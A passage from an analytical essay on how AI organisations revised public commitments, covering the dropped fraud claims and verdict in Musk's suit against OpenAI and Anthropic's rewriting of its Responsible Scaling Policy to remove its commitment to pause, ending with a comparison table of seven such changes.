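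OpenAI's main explanation is that it needed far more money for computing than a charity could raise. Its lawyers said at trial it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

The founders had some reason to think otherwise in 2015. When they launched OpenAI that December, they said that backers had committed $1 billion and that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. They said their aim was to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They seemed to have plenty of money, though anyone could have guessed that computing might become expensive.

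By November 2017 both sides of that calculation had changed. Brockman recorded Musk's complaint that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash and that other people named on the website had given nothing. The founders needed at most $150 million for 2018, and Brockman thought more money would not make them move faster at that point. But they told Musk they would eventually need $10 billion, a sum he thought impossible to raise. The estimate proved reasonable, as Microsoft agreed to invest $13 billion between 2019 and January 2023.

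The cost of computing is a good explanation of why people who sincerely founded a nonprofit in 2015 wanted something else two years later. It explains their assurances about the nonprofit much less well. The founders were already worried about the cost when Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and when Brockman said in January 2018 that OpenAI would try its best to remain one, so the cost does not excuse those assurances.

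OpenAI makes its position harder to defend by writing that the founders could already see in November 2017 that staying "solely a non-profit indefinitely" would not work. If they could see that in November, Brockman's words in January gave Musk too hopeful a picture. OpenAI could answer that an organisation with a for-profit subsidiary is still a nonprofit. That is true of its legal form, but Musk may have understood something different.

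Money for computers may not have been the only motive. Brockman's question about reaching $1 billion concerned his own finances, and a for-profit company could make its founders rich as well as pay for chips. The founders may have wanted both, so the stated reason can still be true.

### The order sending the claims to trial

The fraud claims had survived an early challenge in May 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Judge tosses most of Elon Musk's OpenAI suit, but fraud claims remain* (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that the alleged assurances were specific enough to be more than puffery. She dismissed the claim that OpenAI had broken an express contract, because Musk could point only to a series of emails.

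OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a claim without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 15 January 2026. At this stage a judge must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side that wants a trial, so she found only that a jury could reasonably disagree about whether anyone had deceived Musk.

Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". OpenAI objected that Altman and Brockman gave the disputed assurances after Musk had donated most of his money. She replied that this affected the amount of damages or the time limit for suing, but did not rule out fraud. The objection would still have mattered at trial, because the late assurances could have cost Musk only about a quarter of his donations. He gave about $38 million in all, just under $10 million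 of it after he left the board.

Reliance was also in dispute. Musk had testified that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled", and he stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million. That suspicion suggests he may not have been relying on what he was told. But he kept paying for OpenAI's offices until September 2020, and said he did so because he understood that it would remain a nonprofit. The judge left the question to the jury.

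The last issue was whether Musk had sued in time. A plaintiff in California has three years to sue for fraud from when he discovered it or should have discovered it. Musk sued in August 2024, so his claim was too late if he should have known by August 2021. Altman had sent him an outline of the for-profit subsidiary's terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk had answered neither. Musk argued that these disclosures hid the scale of the change. Altman had told him that investors "should never expect a profit", although OpenAI had capped their returns at more than $250 billion. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all of its assets out of the nonprofit.

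### Musk drops the fraud claims

The jury never considered promissory fraud because Gonzalez Rogers let Musk drop his fraud claims on 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, report that this left two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint.

Musk said he dropped his fraud claims to "streamline" the case. He may also have had little left to gain from proving fraud. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026) explains that he had given up compensation for himself and was now asking for any money to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. The judge had ruled that without compensation he could not seek punitive damages. Outsiders can therefore infer little from his decision about how strong he thought the evidence was.

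Musk's remaining claims against OpenAI were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. To prove breach of trust, he had to show that he gave money for a specific charitable purpose and that OpenAI used it for something else. He no longer had to prove what Altman or Brockman had intended in 2017.

The notes still came up in court because Musk's lawyers wanted jurors to distrust the founders. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the jury that no evidence showed its leaders had committed to keeping it a nonprofit.

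### The verdict, and what it left undecided

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of discussion, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. According to The American Bazaar, that finding required the harm to have occurred before 5 August 2021 for one claim and before 5 August 2022 for the other. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have ignored its finding, but she adopted it and dismissed the claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

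No court has decided whether Altman or Brockman deceived Musk. The jurors' form did not include the fraud claims, and the jurors stopped at its first question.

Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. Daily Journal quotes OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, as saying that the jury had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts", but the jury had made no such finding about 2017. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!", although the jury had not found that they did it.

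The verdict has some bearing on how openly OpenAI changed, because if Musk should have understood by 2021 what was happening, the change was not completely hidden from him. But someone can learn in 2019 or 2020 that an organisation has changed and still have been deceived about its plans in 2017.

Musk said the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Swift (2026) reported on 26 May that his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on competition law, in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that an appeal would depend on a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood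 that OpenAI had changed. If Musk won on that point, a new trial would presumably concern the two claims he kept, so a court may never rule on what Brockman meant in November 2017.

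## Anthropic's scaling policy and the dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic has kept every version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, online since 2023, and several employees have argued about it in public under their own names. Nobody has published private notes from Anthropic's founders like the ones Musk's lawyers obtained from Brockman. For more than two years, the policy committed the company to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

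Critics say Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on. The company says it had always expected to revise the policy and did so because of what it learned from using it. Most of what it says it learned seems true, but the new evidence justifies dropping the commitment to pause less strongly than the company suggested in its announcement.

### What Anthropic committed itself to in 2023

Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 applied to models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons, and it required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. (Weights are a model's parameters, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.)

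Anthropic made a conditional commitment to pause. If its models outgrew its safeguards, it wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The company was still using such language in May 2025, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

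The policy also had a revision clause, which put no limit on what could be changed. By 2025, any change had to be proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, and approved by the board after it consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable.

### The escape clause and the declaration it called for

Anthropic's policy also had an escape clause in case careful companies stopped scaling while reckless ones continued. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped to devise such policies, had suggested a template for this kind of clause in 2023. It let a company keep scaling only if the company thought the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company then had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities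 that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe, and make clear that the danger was immediate, not hypothetical.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, trace how Anthropic's own clause grew.

| Version | When Anthropic could lower its safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | In an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" about to cause a global catastrophe |
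| 2.0 (October 2024) | When a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | It no longer needs an exception for the strictest safeguards, which are now recommendations to the whole industry |

Under version 2, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, "including its own", and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to act. This requirement is close to METR's declaration, though Anthropic would not have had to say outright that its own work was unsafe.

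Williams and Freund conclude that the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. They are right, but the condition was hard for a leading company to meet, because the clause applied only if someone else had reached the threshold or was about to, and a company well ahead would reach it first. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic now says it is willing to be first.

Anthropic used the revision clause, not the escape clause, to drop its commitment to pause. It therefore did not have to show that a rival had behaved recklessly, and it did not declare an immediate danger. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea and led the rewrite at Anthropic, had considered waiting until the escape clause applied. He expected invoking it to alarm nobody and to teach other companies that they could scrap safety commitments when these became inconvenient. He preferred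 to argue openly for a revision. But removing the commitment before it applied may teach other companies much the same thing.

### Defining ASL-4

In version 1.0, Anthropic also committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", which would have meant knowing what the next level of danger looked like before building a model one level below it. It dropped this commitment in version 2.0.

Few people seem to have noticed the change until 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and a journalist asked where the definition of ASL-4 was. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". An Anthropic employee called the charge false, saying that the current policy listed the abilities that would require ASL-4 protection and that the company had tested Opus 4 for them.

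The employee was right about the abilities. But in 2023 Anthropic had also committed to preparing tests for early warning signs, and it never described the ASL-4 safeguards in much detail. Its main list of versions did not mention that it had dropped the commitment, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. The change was not quite silent, but anyone who had relied on the 2023 sentence would have had to look for it.

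Anthropic later described its 2023 undertaking as weaker than it was. It had used the word "commit" in 2023, but when Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it wrote that it had intentionally left the later levels largely undefined and "hoped to develop them in more detail".

### The security standard, narrowed eight days before a release

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote about who its ASL-3 security had to stop. The footnote had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision in its list of versions.

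In a fuller account nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that people inside Anthropic had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required the company to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met.

If the stricter reading was correct, this was the first real test of the 2023 commitment. Anthropic had a model ready but could not meet the security standard for it, and it changed the standard instead of delaying as the policy called for. If the looser reading was correct, Anthropic only tidied up a footnote, though the timing was suspicious. Either way, Anthropic would have told readers more by writing "we had asked for something we could not achieve" than by writing "minor revision".

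The release also contains good evidence that Anthropic took the policy seriously. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it adopted them because it could no longer rule this out. A company looking for a way round its policy could easily have said that the evidence fell short. Anthropic seems to have wanted both to follow its policy and to ship on time, and it adjusted the policy where the two conflicted.

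### The failures Anthropic reported itself

With version 2.0 Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed version 1.0, and listed four failures.

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- It left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.
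- In one subject it had not designed its tests to leave the safety margin that the policy mentioned, which was meant to catch danger well before a model reached it.

Anthropic said that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay is trivial, but the missing techniques are more serious, because a weak test may make a model look safer than it is.

For three of the four, Anthropic's remedy included changing the policy's text. It extended the testing interval to six months, removed the ambiguity about replacing tests, and noted that it could not yet predict the safety margin with confidence. It concluded more generally that its policies needed more flexibility and that it had to track compliance better. Some of this was sensible, since a rushed test is worth little. But a company that relaxes a standard after missing it needs to explain why the old one was wrong, and Anthropic did so only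 briefly.

Anthropic's admission of these failures is modest evidence of honesty. Outsiders could not have discovered most of them, and a company that cared only about its reputation would have kept quiet about the testing techniques. But small admissions do a company little harm, and they can make it look more candid than it is about larger matters.

Anthropic's redlines, copies of the policy with every change marked, let readers find a changed footnote without trusting the company's summary. Its list of versions includes a redline for version 2.2 and each version from 3.1 onwards, but not for 3.0, which changed the most. A redline of a complete rewrite might have been nearly unreadable, but without one, readers depended more than usual on the announcement.

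### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic divided its old requirements into things it would do regardless of what its rivals did and things it thought the whole industry should do. According to Williams and Freund, it kept all its existing safeguards, including those for ASL-3. But Anthropic had planned to require itself to have security strong enough to protect model weights from hostile states, and it now made this a recommendation to the industry instead.

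Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. It lists goals for its safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it calls public but not "hard commitments". It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the danger from its models, including some it has not released, and explains why it decided to go ahead. If that decision depends partly on comparing its own risk with that of other companies, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promised to try to match any rival with better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

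The announcement is long and fairly frank about what had gone wrong, but it never uses the word "pause". Anthropic wrote of "more realistic unilateral commitments" and of separating its plans from its recommendations. Karnofsky, writing the same day, called the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause the biggest change in the new version. Someone who read only the official post could have missed this. The press was blunter, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* opened by saying the company had dropped its pledge.

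### Three explanations with different emphases

In its announcement, Anthropic attributed the change to a combination of three problems. Tests could not clearly show whether a model was dangerous, so the results did little to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. The safeguards the policy would require at higher levels were also very hard for a company to achieve alone.

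Karnofsky mentioned all of these but ranked them differently. He wrote that the revision was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws. He denied that Anthropic had just discovered that strong regulation was unlikely, which he thought had been clear for some time. He thought the old rules had distorted the company's priorities and its judgment of risk, and he wanted them removed whatever the federal government did.

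Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, emphasised competition when he spoke to TIME. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". Kaplan also denied that the change was a U-turn.

These explanations are compatible, and colleagues often support a decision for different reasons. If the company had invented an excuse, its staff would probably have given more consistent explanations. But because the reasons differ, it is important to ask which were new and which support dropping the commitment to pause rather than changing the policy in some other way.

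| Reason | Kind | New since 2023? | Does it support dropping the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick tests no longer show whether a model is dangerous | Experimental finding | Mostly | Weakly |
| A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results | Experimental finding | Yes | Weakly |
| Rivals will not stop | Fact about the world | No | Yes, if Anthropic's presence makes AI safer |
| Governments have put competitiveness first | Fact about the world | Partly | Yes, if the pause was meant to prompt joint action |
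| One company cannot meet the higher standards in time | Fact, plus a judgment about delay | Partly | Only if delay would be a mistake |
| Rigid rules distort priorities and risk assessments | Judgment about policy design | Yes | Yes, though there are other remedies |

### What the experiments can support

In 2023 Anthropic expected fairly clear lines between models that had a dangerous ability and models that did not. If a model crossed a line, the company would know to act, and the result would help it persuade others. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not show that a model could help a novice make a virus. Anthropic called this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

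Anthropic tried to get out of this zone by supporting what it called an extensive wet-lab trial. In such a trial, researchers decide at random who may use an AI model, then compare how well the groups do real laboratory work. Anthropic said that the results "remain ambiguous", partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. It gave no figures, and Karnofsky described the results that day as forthcoming, so readers could not check the one experiment that Anthropic cited.

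The trial also came too late to have prompted the rewrite. Karnofsky says he began pushing for it in February 2025, and Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, recalls that many staff could read early discussion of something similar that January. This was before the company adopted its ASL-3 safeguards, and about a year before it reported the trial's results as ambiguous. The results may have strengthened the case for a change that people at Anthropic already wanted.

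Anthropic had expected some difficulty with measurement. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) presented the policy to governments and began with the "unique challenges around measuring AI risks" that had led Anthropic to write it. The company says the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it anticipated, which is believable because it could have known measurement would be hard and still underestimated the difficulty.

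Ambiguity does not obviously count against pausing. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted the safeguards once it could no longer rule out the danger, and it could have treated the pause the same way. Whether it should have depends on what the pause was for. If the purpose was to alarm governments and rivals, a pause over inconclusive tests might fail, and Karnofsky feared that it would look like crying wolf. But if the purpose was to stop Anthropic itself from building something catastrophic, not knowing whether a model is dangerous is a reason for more caution. The 2023 text promised that a pause would serve both purposes, but the announcement mainly discusses persuading others.

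### What rivals and politics can support

Competition was expected. METR wrote its escape clause in 2023 because everybody involved could see that some companies might not stop. The announcement also says that Anthropic recognised from the start that it probably could not take the most demanding measures alone.

The political change was more surprising. Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger by the time models reached the higher levels, but found that they had put competitiveness and growth first. This is a good reason to stop expecting a pause to lead to joint action. Williams and Freund add that if regulation is the only solution, Anthropic should be pushing harder for it. Several critics made the same complaint more angrily, since Dario Amodei had often dismissed the idea of a pause in his essays and so helped create the political climate the company now blamed.

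The remaining argument is that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. A commenter later illustrated this with a hypothetical case in which powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Anthropic would then make a good outcome 20 percentage points less likely by stopping alone and letting the rival win.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the gap between the two figures, which Anthropic has to estimate for itself. If the rival's figure is 78%, pausing would lose only two percentage points, and might gain more than that by slowing the whole race a little. A company's leaders are poorly placed to make this estimate, because they chose to work there and stand to become rich if the company keeps going. One critic was astonished at how few people in the debate mentioned this financial incentive.

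Anthropic also made the higher standards sound harder to meet than its evidence showed. It quoted a report by the research institute RAND saying that the top level of security, SL5, is "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund match the old policy's next standard, ASL-4 security, to the level below, SL4, so the quotation does not show that Anthropic's next requirement was impossible.

Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers within about two years, except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by giving security such priority that it had the same effect. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its security could not otherwise keep up, so being unable to keep up is not, without some further argument, a reason to cancel the promise. Karnofsky's further argument was that slowing down unilaterally would be a bad idea on the merits. This is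 a judgment about strategy, and Anthropic could have reached much the same judgment in 2023.

### The rules as a source of pressure

The best argument for the change comes from experience inside the company. Karnofsky wrote that everyone knew that if Anthropic declared a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause or a severe slowdown, which could do the company great damage. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to get worse.

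Other evidence suggests that one threshold was getting close. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of being able to fully automate the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own aims. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on this risk voluntarily, so it did not remove the obligation simply to avoid the work.

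Karnofsky also thought the old rules misdirected effort. Staff had concentrated on a few impressive measures to protect model weights, perhaps at the expense of duller security work. The higher goals were so remote that people either gambled on long shots or hoped the deadline would never come. He compared this to a five-kilometre run, in which someone aiming for a personal record will do better than someone aiming for the world record.

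Anthropic could only have learned this by trying the policy, so it is the clearest case of honest learning among the three explanations. But people are always tempted to decide that a rule does not apply when following it costs money. The usual remedy is to let somebody else decide. Anthropic could have kept its commitment to pause and let outside reviewers judge when a model had crossed the threshold. When someone made a similar suggestion, Karnofsky replied that external review was still experimental and that suitable reviewers without ties to the company were hard to find. That explains delaying outside review better than it explains dropping the commitment to pause.

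Karnofsky's account also shows that the commitment had some force. People would not have felt enormous pressure over a rule they expected to ignore, and he believes Anthropic would never have made its models as resistant to misuse as it did without something like the policy. The 2023 promise was therefore probably sincere, at least on the part of those who had to carry it out.

### Was a revisable promise a promise?

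Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was among the harshest critics. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied up so that he could not follow the Sirens. Many of these conversations began when he complained that Anthropic had broken its promise to stay behind the frontier. The employees answered that this promise had been vague, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment he should hold them to.

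In 2023 a critic wrote that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said that he had only been describing its conditions and had never said that Anthropic would not change them. Thomas agreed that critics were reading too much into that exchange, but he conceded that the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism.

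Habryka argued that if a company can cancel its commitment to pause whenever it no longer thinks pausing is a good idea, it has told people only that it will pause when it wants to. He thought an honest company would have called the policy an internal document that was published for transparency and contained no promises.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. But he had always regarded the policy as a first version. His other large projects had changed almost beyond recognition, and he would have expected the same of this one. He denied that Anthropic could revise the policy at will, since the rewrite had taken him about a year. He also said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom, and who had made plans based on those promises.

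Habryka granted that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent. Another critic was less sure, and quoted a report in which Karnofsky had written that companies would delay development "if needed". Karnofsky answered that he had also discussed escape clauses in the same report. His expectations help to show what METR had in mind, but he joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders intended when they wrote "we commit".

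A promise with a revision clause still constrains whoever makes it. Anthropic had to follow the policy until it changed it, get changes through its board, and publish the result. The dispute is about how much the clause covered. If the laboratory with the translation device had promised the hospital method A, subject to revision, the hospital would have expected changes to the details and perhaps a later delivery date, but not a letter saying that the laboratory now only recommends method A to all manufacturers. Critics of Anthropic similarly said they had expected it to adjust its safeguards, not to remove the promised response from its if-then commitments.

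The employees' assurances matter more than the clause. Readers of the policy could see that it might change, but those who raised that worry with an employee and were told that the company had bound itself had a reason to stop worrying. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* quotes the institute's co-director, Sarah Myers West, who also understood the policy as binding. She took it to mean that if Anthropic's models outran its ability to control them, the company "would stop building them". Williams and Freund say that many people read it this way and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

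Anthropic staff were discussing a replacement for the old policy by January 2025, and by Thomas's account many of them could see something close to the final draft for at least three months before it came out. During this time, Anthropic was still publicly describing the old policy as a commitment not to train dangerous models without safeguards. These discussions don't show that Anthropic had already decided to change the policy, and Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved the change only "very recently". But anyone who took a job at Anthropic in December 2025 because of the commitment to pause would have had good reason to want to know about the draft.

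### Should companies pay a price for changing their minds?

Karnofsky's most important argument is that if people treat every loosened commitment as a disgrace, companies will be afraid to admit mistakes and will keep harmful rules. He wanted critics to ask whether the new policy was better, without starting from a strong presumption against change.

This is half right. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels in ways that made them easy to meet, and that it refused because this would have defeated their purpose. A dishonest company would have found that option attractive, because hardly anyone would have noticed. By announcing that it could not keep the old commitments, Anthropic exposed itself to headlines that it could have avoided. If critics punish that more severely than a quiet redefinition, they will get more quiet redefinitions. (Anthropic's footnote of May 2025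 is an example on a small scale.)

But if people judge each revision only on its merits, a commitment adds nothing. A company will follow a rule it still thinks is good whether or not it promised to. The promise matters only when the company has changed its mind, or has been tempted to, and others want to know whether they can still rely on it.

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for saying in advance that it would not keep its commitments, and noted that hardly anyone wanted it to pause just because it had once said it would. Habryka himself thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But Mowshowitz maintained that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and that having a good reason to break a promise does not undo the harm. He asked the company to stop using the word "committed" for things it only intends to do.

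Williams and Freund were less critical. They first reacted rather negatively, but came to think that the Risk Reports and the Roadmap made up for much of the loss. Of the three options they compared, they preferred the one Anthropic chose, which was to drop the commitment openly and explain why. Anthropic could instead have paused when the time came and fallen behind, or kept the commitment and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They had never thought it likely to pause anyway. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic would be assessing its own work.

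Thomas's admission is a good example of what can reasonably be expected of someone revising a stated plan. He said what people had been led to believe, that the belief was wrong, and that he had contributed to it. This was somewhat embarrassing for him, but it did not require Anthropic to keep a bad policy. In its announcement, the company assesses at length whether the policy achieved its aims, but it makes no comparable admission and does not assess what it owed to those who had believed it would pause.

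### Later versions and the first results

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In version 3.1, from April, it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Every company already has that freedom, whereas Anthropic's 2023 wording was "we commit to pause". Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, which partly answers the complaint that Anthropic assesses its own work. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

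Anthropic has also been open about these smaller changes. It describes most of them on its website, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report.

The Roadmap's early results are mixed as evidence. By 2 April Anthropic had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, but launching a project can take little effort. It then replaced the goal with more detailed ones. A harder goal was to build an internal system at least as good at breaking Anthropic's safeguards as everyone in its bug bounty combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of that goal from February. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported success in October 2026. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had stated the goal precisely enough that it could have failed to meet it.

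### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the commitment to pause, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided it needed a higher standard of alignment and security. It therefore put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safety measures caught up.

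The policy does not seem to have required the delay. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 has Anthropic adopt stronger safeguards than its minimum if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Amodei claimed no such lead, and wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He presented the delay as something Anthropic did "proactively". Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, says the Financial Times reported that Anthropic activated part of the policy shortly before its stock-market flotation. But nothing that Williams and Freund describe in version 3.0 would have required Anthropic to stop training as a result.

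If the delay was real, it was a large sacrifice, since a company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in six weeks. One would expect such a delay if Karnofsky was telling the truth when he wrote that pausing alone might sometimes be right and that he objected only to promising it in advance. The delay also fits the company's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview, which the policy had not required either. A company that had dropped the commitment to pause because it never wanted to slow down would have been less likely to do either.

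Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose so blatant a trick. That is somewhat reassuring, but only Anthropic's staff know when the next training run would otherwise have started. Amodei also gave no measure of the higher standard in the paragraph about the delay, so outsiders cannot use that paragraph to tell in January whether Anthropic has met it, whereas the old policy would have given them a published standard to argue about.

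The delay is also hard to reconcile with what Kaplan told TIME in February. If, as Kaplan argued, Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while rivals raced ahead, it is not obvious why stopping for six weeks helps. Circumstances had changed by the time of the delay, since OpenAI had paused some of its own work over the summer and autumn, and a short delay sets Anthropic back much less than an open-ended one. But Kaplan's argument was evidently too broad, and a more careful version might have allowed a limited commitment to delay.

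Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says he believes AI can be built safely, and adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In 2023 Anthropic made a similar commitment to stop if its safeguards fell short of a published standard, which outsiders could at least try to check, but the trigger is now its leaders' loss of confidence.

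Mowshowitz had predicted in April that Anthropic would use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the risk. He promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". The six-week pause may be too short to count, but it is the first evidence against his prediction, and Anthropic was no longer committed to pausing when it did so.

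## What separates the cases, and how to weigh the evidence

The table compares one main change from each of the seven cases.

| Change | Kind of statement | Stated reason | Results published? | Whom the change favoured | How people learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind cuts work on sparse autoencoders | Plan | Failed tests and known defects | Yes, in detail | Nobody obvious | A post that gave the results |
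| Anthropic releases a Mythos-class model | Plan with a vague condition | Better safeguards | Mostly | Anthropic | The launch announcement |
| Apple delays the new Siri | Plan and prediction, plus a false present fact | First design too unreliable | No | Nobody, though Apple had already sold phones | A brief statement, with reasons three months later |
| OpenAI puts advertisements in ChatGPT | Opinion | Keeping ChatGPT free or cheap | None cited | OpenAI | An announcement that ignored Altman's old remarks |
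| OpenAI's Superalignment team gets far less than 20% of the compute | Commitment | The pledge covered all safety work | No | OpenAI | Press reports, then a reply to senators |
| OpenAI adds a for-profit company | Opinions and plans, given to a donor who wanted a commitment | Cost of computing | None cited | Investors and possibly the founders | An announcement, though Musk says it hid the scale |
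| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | Conditional commitment with a revision clause | Unclear tests, politics and badly designed rules | No figures for the trial it cited | Anthropic | A long announcement that never used the word "pause" |

Five of the seven changes favoured the organisation that made them. Organisations seldom change a plan to make themselves worse off, so self-interest is a weak sign of dishonesty.

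In six cases the stated reason is at least partly believable. The exception is OpenAI's claim that its pledge of computing power had always covered safety work across the company, which is hard to reconcile with the pledge's 2023 wording. Most of the organisations explained the new plan much better than they dealt with the old one. DeepMind's team admitted that its prediction had been wrong, but OpenAI's advertising announcement and Anthropic's announcement of its new policy did not address what people had been led to expect.

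The cases differ most in how much outsiders could check. DeepMind published its scores, and Anthropic published most of its safeguard tests for Fable 5. In the other five cases, the organisation published no results relevant to the change. This counts against a company only if it cited results, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. It cited a laboratory trial but gave no figures for it. OpenAI's decision to sell advertising was not one that an experiment could settle. Secrecy also does not prove that a reason is false, since Apple's account of Siri was largely believable despite it.

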